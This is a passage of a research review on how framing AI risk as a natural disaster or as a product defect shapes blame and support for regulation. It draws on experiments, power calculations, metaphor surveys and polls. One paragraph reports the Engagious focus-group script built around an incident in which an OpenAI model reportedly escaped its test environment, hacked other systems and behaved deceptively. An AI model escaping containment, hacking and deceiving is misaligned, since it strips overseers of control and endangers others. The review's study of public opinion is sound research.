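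| One raised every share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| One moved blame to the victim and user | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

Where the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 under the first of these new answers and $75,000 under the last. In 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share shifted to the victim or the user. In 27 percent, the victim or user gained more of the blame than a proportional increase would give them.

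The stricter figure may still be too high. Some people would probably have changed their answers when dividing the fault a second time even if they hadn't heard about the law, and Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group to show how many. Participants blamed the AI much more often in the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm (37 and 40 percent of answers) than in the two where it had not (10 and 16 percent). This suggests that people often blame an AI system along with its company rather than instead of it.

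### Technical faults, ethical failures and excuses

Coombs's theory of crisis communication predicts that people will hold a company less responsible for a technical accident than for preventable misconduct. Wu (2025) tested a similar contrast in a Taiwanese thesis, *Examining AI Crisis Strategies and Communication Effectiveness Through Situational Crisis Communication Theory*, based on the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car. News reports and company statements presented the crash as either a technical or an ethical problem. Neither the reports nor the statements significantly affected how much responsibility the 402 participants assigned to the company. Wu suggests that people were sceptical of both sources and found it hard to judge responsibility from a short description.

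The theory did better at predicting emotions. Participants felt less sympathy for the company when they thought it could have controlled the crisis, as Weiner would expect. They felt angrier when they thought the damage was greater, and angrier participants had a stronger intention to boycott the company. These are correlations, and an "ethical" problem need not involve negligence, since even a carefully built car can raise an ethical question about whom it should protect. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people ignore the difference between an accident and carelessness.

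Companies can also blame their customers. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) showed 586 Americans a news story that blamed an airline chatbot's failure on the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. The airline then replied that customers had misused the chatbot. When the reply showed no sympathy for customers, the airline's reputation averaged 4.0 out of 7 if the news had also blamed them and 3.5 if it had blamed another party. When the reply was sympathetic, the average was 4.3 in both cases. Sympathy helped the airline even when the news contradicted its excuse. But the researchers combined the stories blaming the airline, the chatbot and the developer, so their comparison cannot show whether blaming the chatbot protects the airline.

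### From blame to regulation

These experiments measured responsibility, fines, reputation or plans to boycott a company, but none asked participants whether governments should regulate AI more strictly. The mock jurors came closest to a policy question because they decided who should pay under existing law. Awad and colleagues argued that juries may be too lenient with the makers of cars that share control with a driver, and that national safety rules may be needed instead, but they did not ask whether participants agreed.

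Ungless and colleagues reviewed research on whether people want to punish AI systems, but deliberately did not cover whether people also want more regulation or punishment for developers. In one set of studies in the review, people wanted to punish an AI system but doubted that this would deter it or give anyone retribution. Such people might be open to regulating the developer as a more useful response, or they might just want the system switched off.

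The link between blame and regulation also depends on whether people have a fixed amount of blame to give. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors had a fixed amount, because their shares had to add up to 100 percent. Petersen and Almor's students rated each party separately, and their average ratings for the company, the AI and the patients add up to 162. People can blame a dog for biting a child and still expect its owner to pay, and they may think about AI the same way. If so, agentive wording could increase blame on an AI system without reducing support for rules on its developer. Petersen and Almor could have tested this by also asking, for example, whether Health A.I. should have needed a licence before it released Dr. A.I.

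## Experiments on AI messages and support for regulation

People can blame a developer for an accident without wanting new rules, so the most direct evidence comes from experiments that give people a message about AI and then ask about regulation. None appears to have compared describing AI risk as a natural disaster or pandemic with describing it as a product defect. Most have compared good news about AI with bad news, or warnings of extinction with warnings about everyday harms. A few told people more about the humans who build AI, which is closer to the difference between the two framings.

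### Good news and bad news

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample about developing, funding and banning AI. Participants who read about AI as social progress supported AI more than those who read about it as a "Pandora's box". Readers could have taken the Pandora comparison to mean that AI's harms would spread beyond anyone's control, much like a pandemic, or that somebody was responsible for releasing them. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs made no difference. The study predates ChatGPT, so few participants can have had much experience of the systems people argue about now.

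Brodeur and colleagues measured support for regulation more directly in their experiment with good and bad news about AI and the environment. On a scale from −100 to 100, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies averaged 42 among people who read neither text. The bad news raised this average by 5.4 points. The good news lowered it by 4.2 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance, although the paper's abstract presents it as a finding. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference.

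The messages changed beliefs much more than policy views. The bad news lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, more than five times its effect on support for regulation. The good news had its largest policy effect on support for subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI, which rose by 15 points. The text had praised this kind of technology, so a message may increase support most for the policy that matches its content. If so, an article about faulty ambulance software could increase support for testing ambulance software but have little effect on support for a general licensing law.

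Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement about AI and jobs raised demand for political intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and their optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, perhaps because it included a promise to protect workers as well as promote the technology. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent were in favour of intervention, which implies an SD of 48 points, so the pessimistic statement had an effect of 0.14 SDs. A real speech would probably have a smaller effect, because participants in the experiment had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue.

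The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic beforehand. This is encouraging for campaigners because it suggests that opinions about AI and jobs are less fixed than the views on nuclear power that Boscarino found among Republicans.

But when participants were given a choice of three Change.org petitions, those who had read the pessimistic statement were no more willing to sign than those who had read nothing. The optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness by about 3 points. Overall, 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of the sample signed one. The polling company had insisted that the link come at the end of the survey, which may have reduced the number of signatures.

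About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. They note that a lot had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. The smaller sample also made a partly faded effect hard to detect. With about 750 people in each group, the researchers had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original 0.14 SDs.

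### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Extinction warnings often mention pandemics, so they are probably the most common natural-disaster framing the public hears. Critics argue that these warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias, and that the distraction benefits technology companies. If the critics are right, natural-disaster framing could weaken support for fixing faulty products now on sale.

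Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in total, for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Three groups each read five news headlines and their short opening texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A fourth group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in writing quality.

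The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of such harms somewhat lower, but this result was borderline after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, and did not recur in the third. Whatever they read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

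Hoes and Gilardi's article does not show whether extinction warnings increase support for regulation. They asked participants about AI governance and about a petition for responsible AI development, but reported only how the headlines affected views of AI's risks and benefits. Their data are public, so other researchers could look for an effect on policy support.

### Messages about the people behind AI

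The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The institute is a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to present social issues. It ran the surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, starting before OpenAI released ChatGPT and finishing about four months afterwards. People's first reactions to messages about AI may be different now that many of them use chatbots every week.

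Each participant read one short message or none. The three surveys used 32 messages, mostly about bias. Some explained that AI is only as good as the data it learns from. Others described the people who choose the data, design the system and check the results. Two messages in the second survey were almost identical, but one said society had a responsibility to make AI safe and the other said the government did. In a similar pair in the third survey, one message blamed the rich and powerful and the other blamed big corporations.

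The message closest to product-defect framing accused companies of "low standards or irresponsible programming practices" and said nobody held them accountable, but it did not describe a specific product failure. No message presented AI as an outside force that people had to prepare for, so the two framings could not be compared directly.

The policy questions, on the other hand, suited the subject well. In the second and third surveys participants rated ten proposals, including:

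- a right to sue companies whose AI products cause harm
- a duty on companies to investigate and fix problems with their products, rather like a recall
- two independent audits of the data behind each product
- a new federal commission to regulate AI

These questions could have shown whether a message that blames companies increases support for lawsuits more than support for a new regulator. But FrameWorks combined answers to related questions into a single score, which would hide opposite effects on different policies, and its published graphs cover only beliefs about AI. A later guide for campaigners, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises that presenting AI as an issue of power increases support for regulation, but it doesn't give the size of the increase.

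The effects on beliefs were modest. Two messages about human involvement lowered agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 and 6 percent compared with no message. Saying that AI "echoes" society's biases raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by less than 2 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. Adding that AI echoes the interests of the powerful brought the increase to 6.5 percent. With 32 messages tested, some results are probably flukes. Even if no message had a real effect on a given belief, about 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 of them would be expected to reach statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level.

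FrameWorks also discussed its messages with 36 people in focus groups and 100 in interviews. Some participants first described AI as an external force that could take over society. After reading that AI finds patterns in data but is not conscious, they talked about it as something that people control, and they seemed less afraid. This change is close to the difference between the disaster and defect framings. In terms of the theory, the same message increased perceived controllability and reduced dread, so it could raise or lower support for oversight.

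FrameWorks welcomed both changes because it considers the fear of a takeover a misconception. The scientists who signed the 2023 extinction statement would disagree, and a campaigner who wants a pause in AI development might not want that fear to fade. The evidence is also weaker than a survey experiment would give, because participants were talking to a researcher or one another and there was no comparison group.

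The FrameWorks Institute advises campaigners not to present AI as "an unstoppable force beyond human control", a description that fits natural-disaster framing. It also advises against a narrow version of product-defect framing, in which bias is described as a glitch, because people may then treat bias as a rare fault and miss its social causes. A campaigner who follows this advice would describe AI as something companies make, but would say that it causes harm even when it works as designed.

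### Message tests by campaigners

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should talk less about extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want to mobilise the public to support AI regulation. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group.

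Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger that resembles nothing in their own lives. Films about nuclear war, such as *The Day After* (1983), did move the public, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to viewers knowing what had happened to Hiroshima and many having lived through the Second World War. Comparing AI risk to a pandemic might make the danger more familiar, because most adults remember COVID-19, but people would still avoid reminders of death.

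Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and several international events, and rose only in late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. Those reports concerned a particular company's product and an identifiable victim, so the rise is consistent with the idea that product-defect framing increases interest in regulation. But the reports were also about the death of a child, which may also have drawn interest, and people who search for regulation don't necessarily support it. A ranking of themes also doesn't show how much any of them changes policy views, which would take a survey experiment.

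The research firm Engagious reached a different view of catastrophic risk in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which summarises two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to show which lines they like. The first-round script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as reasons to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

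Between the rounds, details emerged of what Engagious calls the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The second script used this story instead of the executives' warnings. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and future dangers that had sounded speculative now seemed plausible to them.

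This is a useful lead but poor evidence of cause, because Engagious compared one round with the next and did not randomly assign people to hear the incident or the warnings. It also changed other parts of the script. For example, the second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Engagious was also not a neutral tester, since it called the script in favour of AI the "opposition".

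The story also has elements of both framings. OpenAI built the model and failed to contain it, which sounds like a defective product. But the model itself escaped and used deception, and participants compared it to films such as *Terminator*. Engagious does not report whether they blamed OpenAI. A proper experiment could describe the same incident in two ways, as the company's failure to contain the model or as the arrival of a danger that nobody can contain.

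Comparing people before and after a message has a similar weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a poll of 89 people at a public lecture event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and they agreed more strongly that the risk should be a global priority. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from answering the same question twice among other worried people. The audience had also chosen to attend and was already far more alarmed than most of the public.

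### When most people already agree

Participants in the first round of Engagious's focus groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Because support was already this broad, messages probably have little room to increase it.

Suppose a message persuades one in ten of the people who do not yet support a policy. If 40 percent support it at first, support rises by 6 points, a tenth of the remaining 60 percent. If 80 percent support it at first, support rises by only 2 points. A researcher would need about six times as many participants to detect the smaller change, and might conclude that the message had failed although it was just as persuasive.

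Support for regulating AI is high. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65 percent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8 percent said that it had done too much. Fewer Republicans (53 percent) than Democrats (77 percent) said "too little", so a message might seem to work better on Republicans simply because more of them had yet to agree.

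The experiments suggest that support still has room to rise when surveys ask broad questions about regulation. If support had reached a ceiling, messages should lower it more easily than they raise it. In the study by Battiston and colleagues, the pessimistic statement instead raised demand for intervention by more than twice as much as the optimistic one lowered it. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news also had a slightly larger effect than good news. Ceiling effects are more likely when questions ask about specific, popular policies. Engagious found that conservatives preferred particular safeguards to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy.

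Asking people to choose between proposals is one way to avoid a ceiling effect. Lundgren and Tallberg had respondents both choose between pairs of proposals and rate each proposal from 1 to 7. The choices showed a clear preference for safety, but even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint, so the ratings alone might have suggested that people would accept almost anything. An experiment on the two framings could likewise ask people to choose between funding emergency planning and funding inspections of AI companies.

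Researchers can also tell respondents about a policy's costs. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 American adults in the summer of 2025. Many were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals then before Congress. This support seems firmer than agreement with a one-line question, but because all respondents were given the same arguments, the survey cannot measure the effect of each one.

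Messages might have more effect on a different belief, whether existing rules are strong enough. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's views of current European Union rules were among the best predictors of their support for legal requirements for AI. Awareness of AI did not translate directly into such support. These are correlations, but they suggest that an article about a defective AI product would build more support for regulation if it added that no law had required anyone to test the product.

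### How many participants an experiment needs

The effects in these experiments are small, so researchers need large samples to detect them. By convention, they accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect, and want at least an 80 percent chance (called the power of the study) of detecting an effect that is real. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

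n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in SDs, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent limit on false alarms and 0.84 from the 80 percent power. For an effect of 0.1 SDs, which is close to the average for political metaphors, this gives:

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 = 1,568

An experiment needs about 1,570 people per group. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or nearly 6,300 per group.

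The same formula gives the smallest effect each experiment could reliably detect. The calculation uses the exact group sizes for Battiston and colleagues and assumes equal groups in the other studies.

| Comparison with people who read no message | People in the two groups | Smallest effect (SDs) |
|---|---|---|
| FrameWorks, any one message | 225 and 225 | 0.26 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, bad news | 860 and 430 | 0.17 |
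| Hoes and Gilardi, second experiment | 750 and 750 | 0.14 |
| Battiston and colleagues, pessimistic statement | 2,650 and 3,304 | 0.07 |

Only the last experiment was large enough to reliably detect an effect of 0.1 SDs. FrameWorks had less than a one-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size from any one message, so we would learn very little if a message about companies appeared not to change policy support in its surveys. Judging from the figures Brodeur and colleagues report, the bad news about AI's energy use had an effect of roughly 0.11 SDs on support for regulation. Their experiment couldn't reliably detect an effect that small, so they probably had some luck, and studies that detect an effect by luck tend to overestimate it.

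An experiment comparing natural-disaster framing, product-defect framing and a neutral account would need about 4,700 people to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two of them. Testing whether the gap between two framings differed by 0.1 standard deviations from Republicans to Democrats would take four times as many people per group, even with equal numbers from each party.

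The required sample size also depends on the policy. In the invented example from the theory section, product-defect framing raised support for liability by 0.18 SDs and lowered support for a pause in AI development by 0.08 SDs. Detecting the first effect would take about 480 people per group, while detecting the second would take about 2,450. A study with 1,000 people per group would probably detect the increase in support for liability but miss the decrease for a pause.

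## Surveys and interviews: how the public itself describes AI risk

In an experiment, researchers choose which comparison to AI risk people read. Surveys and interviews can show which comparisons people make unprompted and how much oversight they already want, but they can't show that the comparisons caused people to want oversight.

### What people compare AI to

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of such comparisons. The researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific, for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Each participant completed a sentence that began "AI is like" and gave a reason. The researchers discarded answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 comparisons.

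They used software to convert each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped answers with similar numbers into 50 clusters. They then merged the clusters by hand into 20 types. For example, they combined a cluster about chefs mixing ingredients with one about stringing ideas together. About 90 percent of the answers ended up in one of the 20 types, including these:

| Type | Share of answers | Typical examples |
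|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Calculator, hammer, Swiss Army knife |
| Brain | 10% | A brain without emotions |
| Search engine | 9% | A version of Google that answers directly |
| Assistant | 8% | A fairly reliable employee |
| Computer | 7% | Powerful software |
| Lifeform | 2% | A tree or an ecosystem |
| Unexplored realm | 2% | The ocean, a jungle, outer space |
| Thief | 0.5% | A plagiarist, a stealer of jobs |

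None of the 20 types was a natural disaster or a faulty product. The types closest to nature, lifeforms and unexplored realms, made up less than 4 percent of the answers, and people who compared AI to an unexplored realm mostly wrote about discovery rather than danger. One participant compared AI to a tsunami because it "hit suddenly and spread out fast", but that answer was grouped with comparisons to oceans and jungles. Other comparisons to disasters may also have been classified under other types, or may be among the tenth of answers that fitted no type.

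Products were much more common. Tools, search engines and computers accounted for 26 percent of the answers, but people usually had a working product in mind. Some who mentioned bad results blamed the user. One participant compared AI to a calculator that "still needs input to have an accurate output", and another to a hammer that can build or destroy.

So few people mentioned disasters or defects partly because Cheng and colleagues asked for the best metaphor for "how AI works", and somebody who fears a catastrophe may still think that AI works like a search engine. A question about what the dangers of AI are like would probably have produced more comparisons to storms and car crashes.

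A few participants compared AI to dangerous things that fit neither the natural-disaster nor the product-defect framing. One compared it to a golem, a figure from Jewish folklore that turns on the person who brought it to life. Another compared it to a runaway train that "we can't stop" at this point. Golems and trains have makers, as products do, but in these comparisons nobody can control them. People may therefore hold a company responsible for creating AI while doubting that anyone, including the company, can still control it.

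The researchers also measured how human-like each comparison was. They had a language model estimate how likely "he" or "she" was to fit in place of "AI", and how likely "it" was:

score = log (probability of "he" or "she" / probability of "it")

"He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher gets a positive score and counts as human-like. If the two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2, the score would be log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Human-like comparisons became 34 percent more common over the study period, as comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants increasingly replaced those to computers and search engines. The comparisons also became warmer in tone but presented AI as slightly less competent.

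This trend might make product-defect framing feel less natural, because people don't usually call a friend or a teacher defective. But the data end in August 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. The sample was also young, with people aged 65 or over making up at most 2.7 percent of participants in any month. The researchers asked about trust in AI and willingness to use it, not about regulation. People who compared AI to a thief trusted it much less than others did, but only 57 people made that comparison.

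A German survey asked about risk more directly. In June 2023, interviewers telephoned 1,506 people aged 14 and over and asked those who saw AI as a risk to explain why. *Understanding support for AI regulation* groups the reasons into five themes: jobs, loss of control, misuse and poor regulation, data and misinformation, and wider effects on society. Natural disasters and product faults are again missing, although answers mentioning either could have been placed under these broad themes. Misuse and poor regulation share a theme, so the grouping also doesn't show whether people blamed users or the government.

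### Seeing AI as a product without seeing a defect

The FrameWorks Institute studied what it calls cultural mindsets, the assumptions behind people's opinions. One person can hold several that conflict. People generally assume that technology exists to make life easier, so they expect AI to be helpful. But they also see AI as a rival to humanity that will take jobs and make people lazier. They think of it as a consumer product, a luxury that only some people can afford. When AI causes harm, they tend to blame "bad actors" who misuse it rather than the companies that make it.

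Here is how each of three of these assumptions might lead a reader to explain the invented ambulance failure, with product-defect framing added for comparison:

| Assumption | Why the ambulances went astray | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI against humans | The city replaced people with a machine | Bring back human dispatchers |
| AI as a consumer product | The city bought a cheap system | Buy a better one |
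| Bad actors | Somebody misused or hacked the system | Punish that person |
| AI as a defective product | Ostrell sold a system that was not safe enough | Require tests, or make Ostrell pay |

The second and fourth readers both see the dispatch system as a product, but only the fourth has a reason to want rules for Ostrell. A person who thinks as a consumer expects quality, such as the comfort of a car's seats, to depend on price, and leaves buyers to choose how much of it they want. A defect is a failure to meet a standard that applies at any price, such as the requirement that even a cheap car have brakes.

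Calling AI a product may therefore do little to increase support for oversight, because many people already think of it as one. A message would also have to explain what standard the product should have met and how its maker fell short. Otherwise people may blame the customer for choosing badly or using the product carelessly, much as the public once blamed drivers for nearly everything that happened in a car crash.

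Mentioning a fault is also not enough to build support for oversight. FrameWorks warns that people can explain away harm from AI as a "glitch", and they may then expect the next update to fix it and see no need for inspections.

This account of public thinking is plausible, but FrameWorks does not estimate how many people hold each assumption. The institute also wants people to see AI bias as a societal problem, and it selected these assumptions partly because they hinder that view.

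A more recent poll of 1,202 American adults, conducted by Quinnipiac University from 24 to 27 September 2026, supports part of the account. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a dean at the university said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. This fits the assumption that bad actors are the main problem.

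But in the same poll, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. An earlier Pew Research Center poll, from April 2025, found that 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Evidently, people can worry about criminals and still distrust companies. Misuse also doesn't necessarily excuse the maker, since a company can often make its product harder to misuse. FrameWorks is probably right that people readily think of the user, but the polls cast doubt on the idea that they overlook the company.

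### Who should keep AI under control

Polls show that people strongly want AI to be controlled, but are less clear about who should control it. In October 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a polling partnership that includes the Associated Press, published a survey of American adults. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about 8 in 10 said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. About as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers.

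People who agree that AI should stay "under human control" may disagree about what that means. An AI company might say that its engineers already control its systems, a hospital might want its doctors to make the final decisions, and a campaigner might want a regulator to be able to switch a system off. The question also measures whether people want control, not whether they think it is possible.

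Two people quoted in the article illustrate the difference. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job. He mentioned the film *Terminator*, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it", and thought it was simply going to evolve. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, complained that the government would "allow these companies to do whatever they want". Theusch talked about AI roughly as people talk about the weather, while Stewart talked about it as something companies make and governments can regulate.

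Neither of them explicitly compared AI to a disaster or a product, and two people chosen by journalists can't show how common either view is. Theusch was also talking about what he himself can control. He could feel helpless and still think Congress could stop the trucks, so his helplessness is not evidence that he would oppose regulation.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey shows that people want more regulation even when they don't expect disaster. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* is based on 1,330 American citizens, questioned between 17 February and 20 March 2026. These are the shares who thought the government had done "too little" to regulate AI:

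| Expected effect of AI on the United States over ten years | "Too little" regulation |
|---|---|
| Very negative | 83% |
| Equally positive and negative | 57% |
| Very positive | 43% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 40 points, so pessimism and support for regulation go together. But more than two in five of the most optimistic people also wanted the government to do more. Fear is therefore not the only source of support, and a message that calms people would not necessarily eliminate their support.

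Expectations also depended on what AI would be used for. Although 42 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on the country and 17 percent a positive one, 57 percent expected it to help medical research. Comparing AI to a medicine might therefore remind people of AI's potential medical benefits as well as the regulator that keeps unsafe drugs off the market.

None of these questions is about who should pay when AI causes harm. Somebody who thinks the government has done too little could want tests before release, an easier route to compensation in court, or a public fund for victims. Product-defect framing should have its largest effect on which of these people prefer. A pollster could describe a patient injured by a chatbot's advice and ask what share of the cost the patient, the hospital, the developer and taxpayers should each pay. The pollster could then ask the same people whether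 AI needs regulation, to see whether those who want the developer to pay also want the government to inspect it.

### Choosing between packages of rules

People who agree that AI needs regulation may want it for different purposes. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people in seven countries, first asking them to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. The average was 5.3, with country averages ranging from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China. The researchers then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between packages whose features varied at random.

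Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

- Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

Three features with two options each give eight possible packages. Each person saw nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. A person might choose between national safety rules written by technology firms and international innovation rules written by governments. Because the computer varied the features at random, any tendency to choose safety packages more often must come from the packages' purpose.

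Safety had a lead of 12 percentage points, which means that safety packages won about 56 percent of the time and innovation packages about 44 percent. This understates the preference, because many pairs did not differ in purpose. The two packages in a pair were never identical, so each could face seven others, and three of those seven had the same purpose. If all pairs were equally common, safety packages would have won half the time in 3/7 of their contests and some larger share, p, in the remaining 4/7:

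(3/7 × 0.50) + (4/7 × p) = 0.56

When people in a conjoint experiment had to choose between a safety package and an innovation package, they chose safety an estimated 61 percent of the time. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent of Americans put safety before innovation. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first covers seven countries and the second covers only the United States, where the preference for safety was among the strongest. But people in a conjoint experiment also have to weigh other features, so it is harder for them to give the answer that simply sounds right.

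People cared much less about who would write the rules than about what the rules were for. Overall, they preferred government authorities to technology firms by only about 3 points, and for rules on AI at work they had no clear preference. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. These results are more favorable to company self-regulation than one would expect, given that 74 percent of Americans distrust the companies' leaders.

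The word "regulation" can be misleading in surveys. Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, but their preference for safety over innovation was too small to distinguish from chance. They did prefer governments to firms. Some may have understood regulation as the state directing AI development rather than as protection from AI.

Before the experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether AI was an opportunity or a risk to society and how predictable its consequences were. People preferred safety to innovation more strongly if they saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity, found its consequences unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly. Political ideology made little difference. These are correlations, because the experiment randomised the rules and not people's beliefs.

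Perceived risk was related mainly to what people wanted the rules to achieve, and less to whether they wanted governments or firms in charge. If the same holds when a message changes how risky people think AI is, a frightening comparison with a hurricane would make them want more safety without giving them much more reason to prefer a regulator to the companies. Unpredictability could also matter for natural-disaster framing, since people often think of disasters as striking without warning, while a defect that a test would have found sounds more predictable.

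A practical weakness of the survey is that about 39 percent of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to select "Radio" and "TikTok" from a list of news sources regardless of what they used. Excluding these respondents made the preferences slightly stronger, so inattention probably weakened the measured effect rather than creating it.

People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety and more about government authority than people with none of these advantages. Safety raised their likelihood of choosing a proposal by 8.5 points less, and government authority raised it by 8.6 points more. Politicians and their advisers mostly belong to the first group, so they may underestimate how much the rest of the public cares about safety.

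### Perceived risk and support for bans in 2023

An older American survey looked at stronger measures. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used its answers from 1,099 adults, collected between May and July 2023. The paper measured perceived risk by how far respondents agreed, on a scale of 1 to 7, that AI was likely to cause human extinction and that "robots/AIs" might harm them personally, people in the USA and future generations. Agreement was lowest for extinction (3.9) and highest for harm to future generations (5.1).

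People who saw more risk from AI were much more likely to favour slowing its development or banning some advanced systems. With trust, politics and demographics held constant, each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support for slowing AI and 0.59 more for bans. On the original scale, rating the risk 1.6 points higher predicted about 1 point more support for bans. The proposed bans covered activities such as developing AI smarter than humans and building data centres large enough to train it.

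These are correlations, and they are large partly because the questions resemble each other. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. Every statement about risk and every statement about bans was worded so that worried people would agree, so this tendency alone would make the two sets of answers correlate. The questions about slowing AI included one statement worded the other way, which may be why that correlation was weaker.

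The survey contains a small sign of this tendency to agree. Support for government regulation that slows AI averaged 4.9. If people had answered consistently, opposition to the same regulation would have averaged 8 − 4.9 = 3.1, but it averaged 3.4. The difference is small, so the tendency to agree can explain only part of the correlation.

The statements about risk also don't mention companies. They describe robots and AIs as the cause of harm, so they measure something closer to dread than to blame. A person could agree with all four while thinking that AI developers had behaved well. The study is therefore consistent with dread driving support for bans, but it can't test whether blame would drive support as much or more.

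Trust in companies was only weakly related to support for oversight. After accounting for perceived risk, people who trusted AI companies were slightly less supportive of slowing AI down but no less supportive of bans. In the seven-country survey, trust in technology firms was not clearly linked to believing that AI requires regulation. People can think well of a company and still want rules for its products, just as people who trust their doctor usually want doctors to be licensed. This suggests that a message could raise support for oversight without making people think badly of AI companies.

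### Comparisons inside poll questions

Some polls build a comparison into the question. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. About the same share wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals with extensive testing before deployment".

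That second phrase combines a comparison with a policy. People may have agreed because drugs seemed a good model for AI, or because they like testing and barely noticed the comparison. A pollster could separate these reasons by randomly giving some respondents the original sentence and others the same sentence without the words "like pharmaceuticals". A third group could read that the government should prepare for AI "as it does for hurricanes", though this would change the policy as well as the comparison.

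A survey that put two versions of the question to 1,000 people each would reliably detect a difference of about 6 points when support is near 73 percent. Experiments on metaphors suggest that a single comparison usually changes support by less than that. The institute's 73 percent is therefore good evidence that people support drug-style testing as a whole, but it doesn't show that the comparison with drugs persuaded anyone.

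The answer "slow, heavily regulated" combines a preference about pace with one about regulation. A person who wants strict rules and rapid progress, perhaps because AI might cure a relative's illness, has to decide which matters more. Only 5 percent wanted development to be as fast as possible.

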